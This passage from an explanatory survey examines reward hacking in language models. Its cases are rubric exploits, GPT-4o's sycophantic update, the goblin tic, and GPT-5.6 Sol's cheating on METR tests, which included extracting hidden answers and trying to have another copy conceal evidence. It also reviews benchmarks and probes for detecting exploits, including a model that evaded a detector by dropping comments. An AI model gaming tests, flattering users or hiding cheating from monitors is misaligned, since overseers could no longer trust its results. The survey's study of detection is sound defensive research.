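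These figures don't describe the answers, so to find out what had gone wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare the judges' explanations in 53,447 cases of rejected credit and write one sentence on the reason for each. They then clustered the sentences. In the largest group, with 32.9% of cases, the criterion asked for two things and the answer supplied only one. In another 17.9%, the training judge had inferred a claim that the answer never made. The proportions hardly changed during training or between judges, so a better judge made the same kinds of mistake less often.

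### Read, name, count and regrade

Wang and colleagues took four steps that can be applied to other runs: they read outputs, named the pattern, counted it, and regraded the outputs that had it. The other three cases include only some of these steps. Ziegler and colleagues named and counted the copying but reported no new comparison in which raters had to penalise it, which is one reason both of their explanations remain possible.

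A name for an exploit is useful if two people who apply it to the same output reach the same verdict. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for long engineering tasks, has unusually clear rules for what counts as an exploit attempt. An attempt counts only if the agent (a model that carries out commands) performs the action and the commands themselves show its purpose, as when it edits the program that collects the measurements. Attempts that the agent later reverted, or that a safeguard blocked, also count. The model's stated reasoning can support a finding but is never required, because models reveal very different amounts of it. Language models read every trial, and people checked each counted finding. The released data also includes eleven borderline cases that were not counted.

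Counting an exploit usually starts with a rule that a program can apply, but the share of outputs the rule flags can differ from the exploit's prevalence. Wang and colleagues warn that their rule for outlines also flags legitimate step-by-step advice. Suppose people read a sample and find the exploit in 80% of the flagged outputs and 5% of the unflagged ones (both figures are invented). With 42.6% of outputs flagged, the prevalence would be 0.426 × 0.80 + 0.574 × 0.05, or about 37%.

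Regrading shows how much the pattern matters to the average, since

inflation of the average = prevalence × average unearned reward per affected output.

If all of the flagged outputs from the supervised route are exploits and the regraded scores are right, this comes to 0.752 × 0.57, or about 0.43. The same calculation can also show that a suspicious-looking result is sound. *X-Coder* (2026), a project on competitive programming, examined 700 programs written by its RL-tuned model. Sixty of them (8.6%) contained a hack, usually sample inputs and outputs copied into the code from memory. Hidden tests served as the stricter grader, and 59 of the 60 programs failed all of them. The one that passed also contained a correct general algorithm, and excluding it would only have lowered the pass count from 566 to 565. The hacks may still have received some reward during training, when the reward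 was the share of tests passed.

Stricter instructions can also lower the scores of honest answers, which would make the exploit appear to have raised scores by more than it did. To deal with this, Wang and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini to give two verdicts on every criterion, one that an ordinary grader would give and one that ignores shortcuts. They also instructed the judge not to penalise headings, ordinary mistakes or weak prose, and not to discount real evidence because of a boastful sentence elsewhere in the answer. A script then checks that the judge's quotations match the answer exactly.

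*AdvancedIF* (2025) reports that a model tuned on rubric rewards exploited the reward by claiming success in its answers, with sentences such as "all instructions are followed". The researchers added two criteria, one of them against artifacts such as long self-evaluations. The reward was 1 if an answer met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so a single such claim that the judge caught would reduce it to 0. The researchers write that the two criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they don't report how often it occurred before or after. Without those counts, readers cannot tell whether the claims had appeared in 2% of answers or in most of them, or whether a rarer form remained.

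### Exploits that never become case reports

This evidence is also limited to exploits that someone noticed, and better counting cannot fix that. Most of the patterns above were easy to see. A missing space or a sentence of self-praise stands out on the first page of outputs, and several patterns affected most of the outputs in their run. A plausible but false number in an otherwise sound scientific answer would be much harder to spot, even if the judge rewarded it thousands of times. We therefore cannot tell from published cases how common exploits are, or what share of them people find by reading outputs.

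Researchers may also search some outputs harder than others. In Wang and colleagues' paper, the exploits appear in the supervised route, the baseline their own method is meant to beat. They applied the same phrase search to both routes, but it covered patterns that had become common in the baseline, so a different exploit in the distillation route would have kept its full reward.

On the science questions, Wang and colleagues' models with 3 and 7 billion parameters got higher rubric scores than GPT-5 and wrote longer answers, which invites the suspicion that Ziegler and colleagues had in 2019. Wang and colleagues inspected some of these answers and found that the extra text included intermediate derivations, explicit assumptions and unit checks, all of which a reader would want. But training on thousands of similar rubrics could also raise the scores without improving the science. Nobody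 has identified an exploit in those answers, and there may be none.

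## Cases from released models where averages and reading disagreed

Users of a released chat model read far more of its outputs than any research team could. In both OpenAI cases below, users noticed a problem that the company's measurements had not detected. In the third case, outside evaluators examined a model's test runs and could no longer interpret its score.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

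On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to roll out a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and four days later began to withdraw it. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) describes how the company trained and tested the update and why it went ahead with the release.

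OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small calculation shows how an added signal can do this. Suppose the primary signal takes 0.5 points off a flattering answer, while the thumbs signal adds 3 points. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery now gains 0.2 points overall. At λ = 5, the tilting formula would have divided the odds of a flattering answer by 12 under the primary signal alone, but multiplies them by 2.7 under the combination. (All these numbers are invented.)

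In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this model was too easy to over-optimise. He also quotes John Schulman, who helped measure over-optimisation in 2022 and thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Thumbs clicks always come from the person who wrote the prompt. Someone who wants to quit a job may reward an answer that encourages them, while a stranger comparing two answers might prefer the cautious one.

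Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts that test mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and other qualities. The results generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. But no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, so the model could become much more sycophantic without lowering any of the offline scores. The A/B test's metrics also included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback that training had just begun to reward. If users click thumbs-up on flattery, flattery raises both the reward and the A/B result, so the A/B result does not independently confirm that the model improved.

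Expert testers inside the company also talked to the model. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style. None of them explicitly named sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. "Slightly off" is too vague to count across outputs or to give a grader as an instruction. If a tester had said that the model praised bad plans, colleagues could have given the old and new versions the same 200 bad plans and counted the endorsements. A rise from 20% to 40% would have been more than four standard errors, even if the two sets of answers were independent.

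OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' remarks, but launched it because the signals from users were positive. It later called this decision "the wrong call". It is less clear how much weight the remarks deserved at the time. Lambert points out that new models often seem odd in ways that are hard to describe, and that researchers are used to trusting what they can measure. If testers describe most candidate models as slightly off, the remark carries little information. OpenAI had released several major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, but its account doesn't include testers' opinions of the others.

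OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) to reduce the damage. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its release rules so that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can block a launch. The company also committed to acting on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and planned to let volunteers test some models before launch.

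Under the new rule, a concern can stop a release without quantitative evidence, but the rule doesn't specify how strong the concern must be. Few models might ever be released if one uneasy tester could block a launch, but requiring most testers to agree could have let the April update pass again, since only some of them had spoken up. One workable compromise is to delay the launch by a few days after a vague warning, so that people can read enough outputs to define the problem and count how often it occurs.

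### The goblins (2025–2026)

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the source of a much less harmful habit. The company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI roughly followed the steps of reading, naming and counting used for exploits, but compared rewards instead of regrading.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52% more frequent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming, and a relative increase can sound dramatic when a word is rare. For example, going from 4 mentions in 100,000 responses to 11 is a 175% increase. OpenAI's account does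 not give the actual frequencies.

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the company broke the count down by setting. "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore used the word at 66.7/2.5 = 26.7 times the average rate, and other responses at 33.3/97.5 = 0.34 times the average rate, so there were about 78 times as many mentions per response in the Nerdy setting as elsewhere.

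The goblin mentions were concentrated under the Nerdy system prompt, so the model probably wasn't only following an internet trend, which should have affected all settings more evenly. But this doesn't prove that the reward was responsible, because the prompt asked for playful language and the model might have mentioned goblins simply to follow that instruction.

With help from its coding agent, Codex, OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. Since the comparison holds the task constant, the result cannot be explained merely by some tasks being more likely both to elicit these words and to get high scores.

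This percentage could come from as few as 21 datasets, with higher scores in 16. If the words made no difference and each dataset were a coin toss, at least 16 of 21 would favour them only about 1.3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the company does not report how large the differences in reward were.

The comparison does not show whether the reward model favoured the word itself or the style of the outputs containing it. Outputs that mention goblins may be more playful throughout, and the signal was designed to reward playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with "problem" in a few hundred outputs and scoring them again would separate the two explanations. OpenAI reports no such test. Training would make goblins more common in either case, but the remedy might differ. Developers could correct a preference for the word directly, but if the reward model favoured playful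 style, new creatures might appear after they removed the old ones.

### Why no average moved, and how the habit spread

OpenAI contrasts the goblins with faults that show up as a falling evaluation score or a sudden jump in a training metric. A rough calculation, with invented frequencies and an invented reward bonus, shows why neither was likely here. Suppose that the Nerdy setting had 780 mentions per 100,000 responses, with at most one per response, and that training tripled this to 2,340. If each mention earned an extra 0.5 points of reward, the average reward in that setting would rise by 0.008. When rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 10,000 outputs has a standard error of 0.01, so the rise would be too small to distinguish from sampling noise. Other evaluations would not necessarily fall either, because a single "little goblin" in a correct answer does no harm,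 and the habit irritated only people who met it repeatedly.

The reward applied only in the Nerdy setting, yet the words also became more common elsewhere. OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the Nerdy prompt and found that both increased by nearly the same proportion. This is consistent with mentions being strongly concentrated in Nerdy responses. If the other settings began with 10 mentions per 100,000 responses and also tripled, they would end at 30, and Nerdy responses would still contain two thirds of all mentions.

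The tic could have spread in two ways. First, the same network produces all responses, so an update that makes "goblin" more probable after one system prompt can make it more probable after others. Second, developers reuse some of a model's outputs as example answers for supervised fine-tuning, which can pass a rewarded tic on to the next model. OpenAI searched the supervised data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin".

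This second route makes output tables harder to interpret. A habit in the supervised column is normally attributed to the example answers. For GPT-5.5 that would be correct but incomplete, because an earlier model had written some of those answers after its own training on a reward. Finding the habit's origin would also require outputs from the earlier generations.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and the words became less frequent in GPT-5.4's responses. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy setting but used them more than GPT-5.4 had, even with Nerdy responses excluded, so the instruction to be playful cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-5.5's training had begun before anyone found the cause.

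Employees noticed the goblin references as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. OpenAI had already identified the pattern, so it could add an instruction against it for Codex. For later training, it removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered out training data with creature words. Reading still mattered for the filter, because investigators had found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Results from a model trained after these changes would test the explanation most directly, but the account gives none.

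### What can be learned from a developer's own account

OpenAI wrote both accounts after it knew the outcome and did not publish the outputs behind them. They are still good evidence on some points. Users had seen the sycophancy and the goblins, so the evidence that these problems existed does not rest on OpenAI's word alone. OpenAI's admission that it launched the GPT-4o update despite the testers' concerns is also credible, because it reflects badly on the company.

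The accounts are weaker evidence of causes. For GPT-4o, the thumbs signal arrived together with other changes, and OpenAI says only that user feedback likely amplified the shift. Researchers could measure how much by training versions of the update that each leave out one change and comparing their answers, but OpenAI reports no such experiment. The goblin account has a longer chain of evidence, but outsiders cannot check whether the investigators missed another reward signal or overlooked other words.

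An outside reader also cannot determine OpenAI's motive. Lambert writes that a surprising number of respected people in AI thought OpenAI had made GPT-4o flattering on purpose and withdrew it only because of the reaction. He attributes the flattery to an error in training and evaluation. OpenAI's account supports him, but anyone who distrusts the company will give that little weight. Internal messages and test results from before the launch would be better evidence.

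Hindsight also makes the testers' remark look important, because the model turned out badly. If users had liked the update, nobody would have published the remark. Two investigations of known problems therefore cannot show how often a tester's unease is justified.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol (2026)

In the third case, METR, an outside non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's limited release in June 2026. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test consisted of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

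The success rate on such tasks is an average score, used here to evaluate the model rather than train it. Cheating can inflate it just as an exploit inflates an average reward. METR (2026) counts an attempt as cheating if it improves the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same kind of agent software, the program that lets a model carry out commands.

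The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The upper limit of 11,400 hours would be more than five years of full-time work, and even 270 hours is far beyond the range where METR considers its tasks reliable. At 11.3 hours, as Transformer notes, Sol would be roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, but it would be far ahead of both at 270 hours.

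An invented example shows how the same runs can give such different time horizons. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 10 hours. It cheats on four, solves three legitimately and fails the other three. If the cheating attempts count as failures, the success rate is 30%, and the time horizon is probably below 10 hours. Discarding them leaves three successes in six attempts, or 50%, and a horizon of about 10 hours. Counting them as successes gives 70% and a longer horizon.

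Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model delivers a legitimate solution, but it may underestimate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the attempts is reliable only if the remaining ones are representative. For Sol, discarding them left no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is enormous. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model can satisfy the checker by any means.

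Regrading solved the problem for the answers that claimed to meet their rubric, because they could still contain some real content to grade. It would not work here, since a run that extracts the expected answer may contain no honest attempt. The evaluator would have to close the loophole and run the task again. Clearer instructions might also help, because METR believes the exact wording of prompts and tasks influences how often a model cheats.

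### How METR finds cheating

All three figures depend on which runs METR classified as cheating. If it missed some successful cheats, those runs counted as honest successes under every rule, and even 11.3 hours could be too high. If it wrongly flagged honest successes, the standard rule would make the horizon too short. METR's summary of the Sol evaluation gives examples of cheating but not the number of attempts or how METR identified them.

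METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how researchers looked for cheating by OpenAI's o3 on a set of research engineering tasks. They picked out runs with anomalously high scores and inspected them by hand. This method works best when cheating produces scores that legitimate solutions rarely reach. It is less useful on pass/fail tasks, where a successful cheat gets the same score as a correct solution.

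The second method is to examine the model's reasoning. METR reports in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. OpenAI also gave METR access to Sol's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts, so a similar review was possible for Sol.

Despite the high detection rate, METR was partly reassured, because the cheating was fairly overt and OpenAI's monitoring had caught other incidents, so worse tendencies might be caught too. OpenAI had also refrained from training against the chain of thought, which would have given the model a reason to hide its intentions there. By the same argument, a future model with much less detected cheating would not necessarily be more honest, because it might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI reported already included attempts to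 instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence.

METR was more independent than OpenAI's own investigators, but not fully independent. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions. It also says the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. METR based its judgment that Sol was not far beyond other leading models partly on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. The two organisations agree that Sol cheated. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's own documentation, which acknowledges cases of cheating and of fabricated research results.

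*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none useful. A model cannot get a good score on such a task by extracting a hidden test suite, but it could still exploit the judges' habits, as the 2019 summarisation model may have done by copying whole sentences.

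## Experiments on how well people and models detect exploits

Experiments, unlike published cases, can show how many exploits readers miss, because the researchers know which outputs contain an exploit. They either planted it or tested for it separately.

### Human readers with little time

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. People had between 3 and 10 minutes to decide whether a model's output on a reading-comprehension question or programming problem was correct, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the known solutions. Tuning made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct, rose by 24.1% on the questions and 18.3% on the programs.

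If people accept more of a model's wrong answers after tuning, an approval rating would make the change look like progress. Suppose half of the model's answers are wrong both before and after tuning, and people accept 90% of the correct ones. If they accept 40% of the wrong answers before tuning and 60% after, approval rises from 65% to 75% with no gain in accuracy.

The study's findings are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training set-up unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. They corrected the problems in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. The figures of 24.1% and 18.3% are no longer good evidence that ordinary tuning leads models to mislead people, though Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimising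 for human feedback gives models an incentive to do so.

The results may still be evidence about how well readers detect exploits. The criticism concerns how the models learned. If the human verdicts are sound, hurried people accepted more wrong answers from models that had learned to exploit a faulty reward. Anyone who reads outputs from a suspicious training run is in much the same position. The result would also fit the 2019 summaries, where raters seem to have favoured copied sentences because they were quick to check.

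### Patronus AI's TRACE

Language models can read far more outputs than people can. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE (Testing Reward Anomalies in Code Environments), a benchmark that measures how well models spot exploits. Patronus AI, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, published it in January 2026. TRACE has 517 transcripts of a coding agent working with a user, with about 26 messages in each. The agent works honestly in 249 of them. The other 268 each contain at least one of 54 types of exploit, such as deleting a failing test, hard-coding the expected outputs, or extending a time limit so that slow code passes.

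Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the synthetic transcripts, with instructions to let the exploit emerge gradually from a realistic session. Three software engineers then judged whether each transcript was realistic and whether it contained an exploit, and accepted about 81% of them. Their agreement on the presence of an exploit, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.78 (0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). On average, they rated the difficulty of detection at 2.5 out of 5, where 2 means a few minutes of review and 3 means about fifteen.

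GPT-5.2, the best of six models, had a "detection rate" of 45% when it judged transcripts singly and 63% when it judged them in groups. The paper's introduction describes the 63% as the share of exploits that the model detected, but this doesn't match the paper's own definition of the detection rate, which is a macro F1 score. For exploits, the F1 score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

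Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that contain an exploit, and recall is the share of exploit transcripts that the detector flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The macro score is the average of the F1 for exploit transcripts and the F1 for honest ones. The invented detectors below show what different scores can mean on a set of 268 exploit transcripts and 249 honest ones.

| Detector | Exploits caught | Honest transcripts flagged | Macro F1 |
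|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Very cautious | 12% | 0% | 45% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Cautious | 35% | 0% | 63% |
| Less cautious | 63% | 37% | 63% |

A score of 63% could therefore mean that the detector catches about a third of the exploits with no false alarms, or that it catches nearly two thirds with many false alarms. The score of 45% is lower than tossing a coin would achieve, but tossing a coin would also wrongly flag half of the honest agents. Claude Opus 4.5, at least, was cautious when it judged single transcripts. Every transcript it flagged contained an exploit, but it missed most of the other exploits.

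#### Judging transcripts in groups

In the group tests, a model read five or ten transcripts together and had to pick out the ones with exploits. Claude Opus 4.5's detection rate rose the most, by 34 points from single transcripts to groups of ten. Deshpande and colleagues also report a match rate, which measures how often a model that flagged an exploit described the right type. It improved by about 35% between single transcripts and groups of five, then by much less between five and ten. The size of this improvement is less clear than its direction, because the paper gives GPT-5.2 a match rate of 61% on single transcripts in one place and puts all the models between 35% and 41% in another.

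Match rates also rose as the share of honest transcripts in the group went from 25% to 90%, presumably because a rare exploit stands out against normal work. Late in a training run, an exploit may have spread to most outputs, as the claims of meeting the rubric did in *OPD Before RL*, so a group made up only of the latest outputs may contain little honest work for comparison. Adding outputs from the supervised model, as in a side-by-side table, would supply some honest work. The benchmark doesn't test this directly, because each of its transcripts has its own scenario, while a table compares answers to the same prompt.

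#### Exploits of form and exploits of meaning

The models were much better at detecting exploits that leave a recognisable mark in the code, such as changed tests and hard-coded answers. Match rates for these were between 0.6 and 0.95. Match rates were between 0 and 0.4 for exploits that a reader can recognise only by considering what the user wanted, such as padding code with comments to make it look well documented or taking hints from file names.

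Deshpande and colleagues report that people did well on both kinds. Some of that advantage comes from how the benchmark was built, because human engineers decided which transcripts contained exploits and rejected those that didn't convince them. They rejected more of the subjective types, such as deliberately inefficient code. The researchers also removed transcripts with high disagreement. Exploits that people can't see or can't agree on therefore had little chance of being included.

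Some of the models' supposed mistakes may have been reasonable judgments. Deshpande and colleagues read 34 randomly chosen transcripts for each model and found that the models often treated bad code as poor engineering rather than an exploit. A more explicit prompt didn't change these verdicts. In a real session, a slow algorithm or a repeated block of code could well be poor engineering.

The models also made two kinds of mistake that are harder to defend. They tended to call an agent's work honest if the user in the transcript had accepted it, and to excuse inefficient code or excessive tool use if the agent was open about it. OpenAI made a similar mistake with the GPT-4o update when it gave users' approval more weight than its testers' unease, and the judge in *OPD Before RL* gave full marks to an answer in which the model vouched for its own work. A grader's instructions should probably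 say that neither the user's satisfaction nor the model's own account is enough to rule out an exploit.

Asking a second model may not help much. On these transcripts, the three best models agreed with each other on 90.9% of verdicts, about as often as repeated runs of the same model did (90.1%).

### RH-Detect and the problem of new datasets

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) converted eleven public datasets, including Patronus AI's, to a common format. They tested six fairly inexpensive models on 5,021 outputs from six of these datasets. Each model read one output at a time, with its prompt, and estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, that the output contained an exploit.

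The main measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen output with an exploit gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean output, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With all datasets pooled, the AUROC ranged from 0.817 to 0.962. The table omits Grok 4.1 Fast (0.960), which did not complete all six datasets. For accuracy and false alarms, an output counts as flagged if its score is 50 or more.

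| Model | AUROC | Clean outputs flagged | Accuracy, long tool-using transcripts | Accuracy, other outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

The long transcripts come from Patronus AI's benchmark and from MALT, METR's collection of human-reviewed agent runs. The four stronger models were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on them, mainly because they missed more exploits. Quan and colleagues caution that length may not be the reason, since these two datasets also differ from the rest in their tasks, types of exploit and labelling.

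These results look much better than GPT-5.2's 45%, even on the same transcripts. Qwen 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Llama 4 Maverick, judging transcripts one at a time, would each have been right on at least 64% of the Patronus transcripts even if all their errors on the long transcripts had been on those. GPT-5.2's macro F1 of 45% implies an accuracy below 60% on the benchmark's overall mix. The instructions may explain part of the difference. Deshpande and colleagues asked whether the agent had exploited the evaluation instead of solving the problem, while Quan and colleagues asked how likely it was that the user would want the behaviour flagged.

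Detection also depends on what the detector reads. On a fixed set of 800 outputs, Qwen 3.5 Flash had an AUROC of 0.977 with the full transcript, 0.950 without the evaluated model's written reasoning, and 0.645 with the reasoning alone, so most of the evidence was in what the evaluated model did. When Qwen 3.5 Flash first picked out the suspicious passages and then judged only those, its AUROC was 0.958. This fell to 0.879 when the weaker GPT-5 Nano picked the passages, even though Qwen 3.5 Flash still judged them.

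Quan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to detect exploits on five datasets and tested it on a sixth, repeating this for each dataset. Training raised the average AUROC only from 0.859 to 0.895. The score rose from 0.745 to 0.984 on one dataset but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on School of Reward Hacks, which contains short tasks with an easily gamed metric stated in the prompt. In a separate test, training on free-form outputs gave an AUROC of 0.997 on new outputs of the same kind but 0.445 on multiple-choice questions, slightly worse than guessing. A high score on familiar exploits is therefore weak evidence that a detector will recognise new ones.

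### Learning from attempts or only from successes

Developers want to detect exploits even when the agent receives no reward for them, as when it deletes one failing test but still fails another. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Patronus AI's benchmark, studied what happens when a detector learns only from exploits that succeed.

The dataset contains 173,561 transcripts of Qwen3-8B solving programming problems in up to three rounds. A program first ruled out exploits in transcripts where the agent failed the visible tests and left them unchanged. GPT-5.4 labelled the remaining transcripts, which made up most of the dataset, by checking the final files for tampered tests, hard-coded outputs and similar behaviour. An exploit counted as successful if the solution passed the visible tests but failed a hidden set.

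Jiang and colleagues compared detectors by calculating the AUROC separately for each programming problem and then averaging, so that a detector could not score higher just by identifying the problems where cheating is more likely. Where the agent was free to edit the tests, detectors trained on observed behaviour scored between 0.962 and 0.998 at finding attempts. Those trained on successful exploits scored between 0.133 and 0.650, most of them well below chance, because more than 10,000 transcripts with failed attempts were labelled clean in their training data. Only 294 of the 11,003 attempts in that part of the data had succeeded.

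People reading outputs by hand can easily make the same mistake. If they search only the high-reward outputs, they find the exploits that worked but miss earlier, clumsier attempts, which could show when the behaviour began. *OWE-Bench* avoids this by also counting reverted and blocked attempts.

### Signals other than the text

#### The proxy reward

The simplest alternative to reading is to treat any output with a very high reward as suspicious. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on excessive length, needless refusals and a synthetic form of over-optimisation. Ranking outputs by proxy reward gave an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.79, which is better than guessing but far from reliable.

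Their own method scored between 0.86 and 0.91. Like an output table, it compares the models before and after tuning. A new network receives one output from the tuned model and several from the earlier model, all for the same prompt, and learns to score the tuned model's output highest. Since tuning shifts probability towards outputs with higher rewards, the learned score estimates what tuning rewarded.

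Beigi and colleagues then split the score into many features and looked for those that were unusually strong in a small set of known exploits. Without those examples, the method could show what had changed but not whether the change was good or bad, so somebody has to find the first few exploits another way.

#### Internal activations

While a language model generates output, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that is used to predict something from them, such as whether the output contains an exploit. Jiang and colleagues compared probes with 22 simple features that a program can compute from the final files.

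| Detector | AUROC, agent can edit tests | AUROC, tests are read-only | AUROC, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to judge | 0.672 | 0.995 | 0.785 |
| Features of the final files | 0.991 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Probe of activations | 0.981 | 0.997 | 0.987 |
| Probes and file features combined | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The probe and the file features did about equally well overall, and combining them helped a little. The file features may have had an unfair advantage, because GPT-5.4 saw many of them when it labelled the transcripts. Probes can also raise a warning before the agent has finished writing, which is useful in practice.

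In a small experiment from 2026, a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned arithmetic from a checker with a deliberate bug. The checker accepted the correct answer, but also the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. The model didn't discover the bug by itself. The experimenter then printed that wrong value in the prompt, added an example that copied it, and made the sums longer. About five training steps later, every output copied the value. A probe detected this with an AUROC of 0.998, but a program that compared the answer with the number in the prompt was right every time. When the checker also required written steps, the model didn't learn to fake them, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. This was one tiny model on a toy task, but a simple check of the output is still worth trying before building a probe.

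Jiang and colleagues also used detectors as penalties during reinforcement learning. With a detector based on word frequencies, the model learned to write its exploits with almost no comments, and 339 of 344 then escaped detection. A penalty based on activations kept working. When it was strong, it cut the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%. These runs lasted at most 360 steps, so a model trained for longer might still learn to evade it.

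#### The share of reasoning needed for the reward

A model's chain of thought can be misleading. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, give an example in which a model has to count the ways of arranging seven books. The correct answer, 48, also appears in the prompt as the problem's number. The model's reasoning ends with 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48, but the product is actually 96. The model had copied the answer and made up a calculation to match. A reader who followed the argument without checking the multiplication might not notice.

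Their method is also called TRACE, here short for Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation, and has nothing to do with Patronus AI. It relies on the idea that exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the problem:

1. Cut the chain of thought after a certain share of its length, such as 10%.
2. Make the model answer immediately, and record the proxy reward. For mathematics, the researchers averaged this over five answers.
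3. Repeat with larger shares, and plot the reward against the share of reasoning kept.
4. Measure the area under the curve.

If a model copies its answer from the prompt, it may get a reward of 0.9 at every cut, which gives an area of 0.9. If its reward rises steadily from 0 to 0.9 as it reasons, the area is 0.45. The method flags an output if its area is larger than the average for the model before reinforcement learning.

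Wang, Joshi and colleagues planted loopholes in mathematics and programming tasks and compared the method with large language models that read the reasoning. On mathematics, the method scored an F1 of 0.88 to 0.96, compared with 0.39 to 0.83 for the language models. On programming, it scored 0.59 to 0.65, compared with 0.05 to 0.46.

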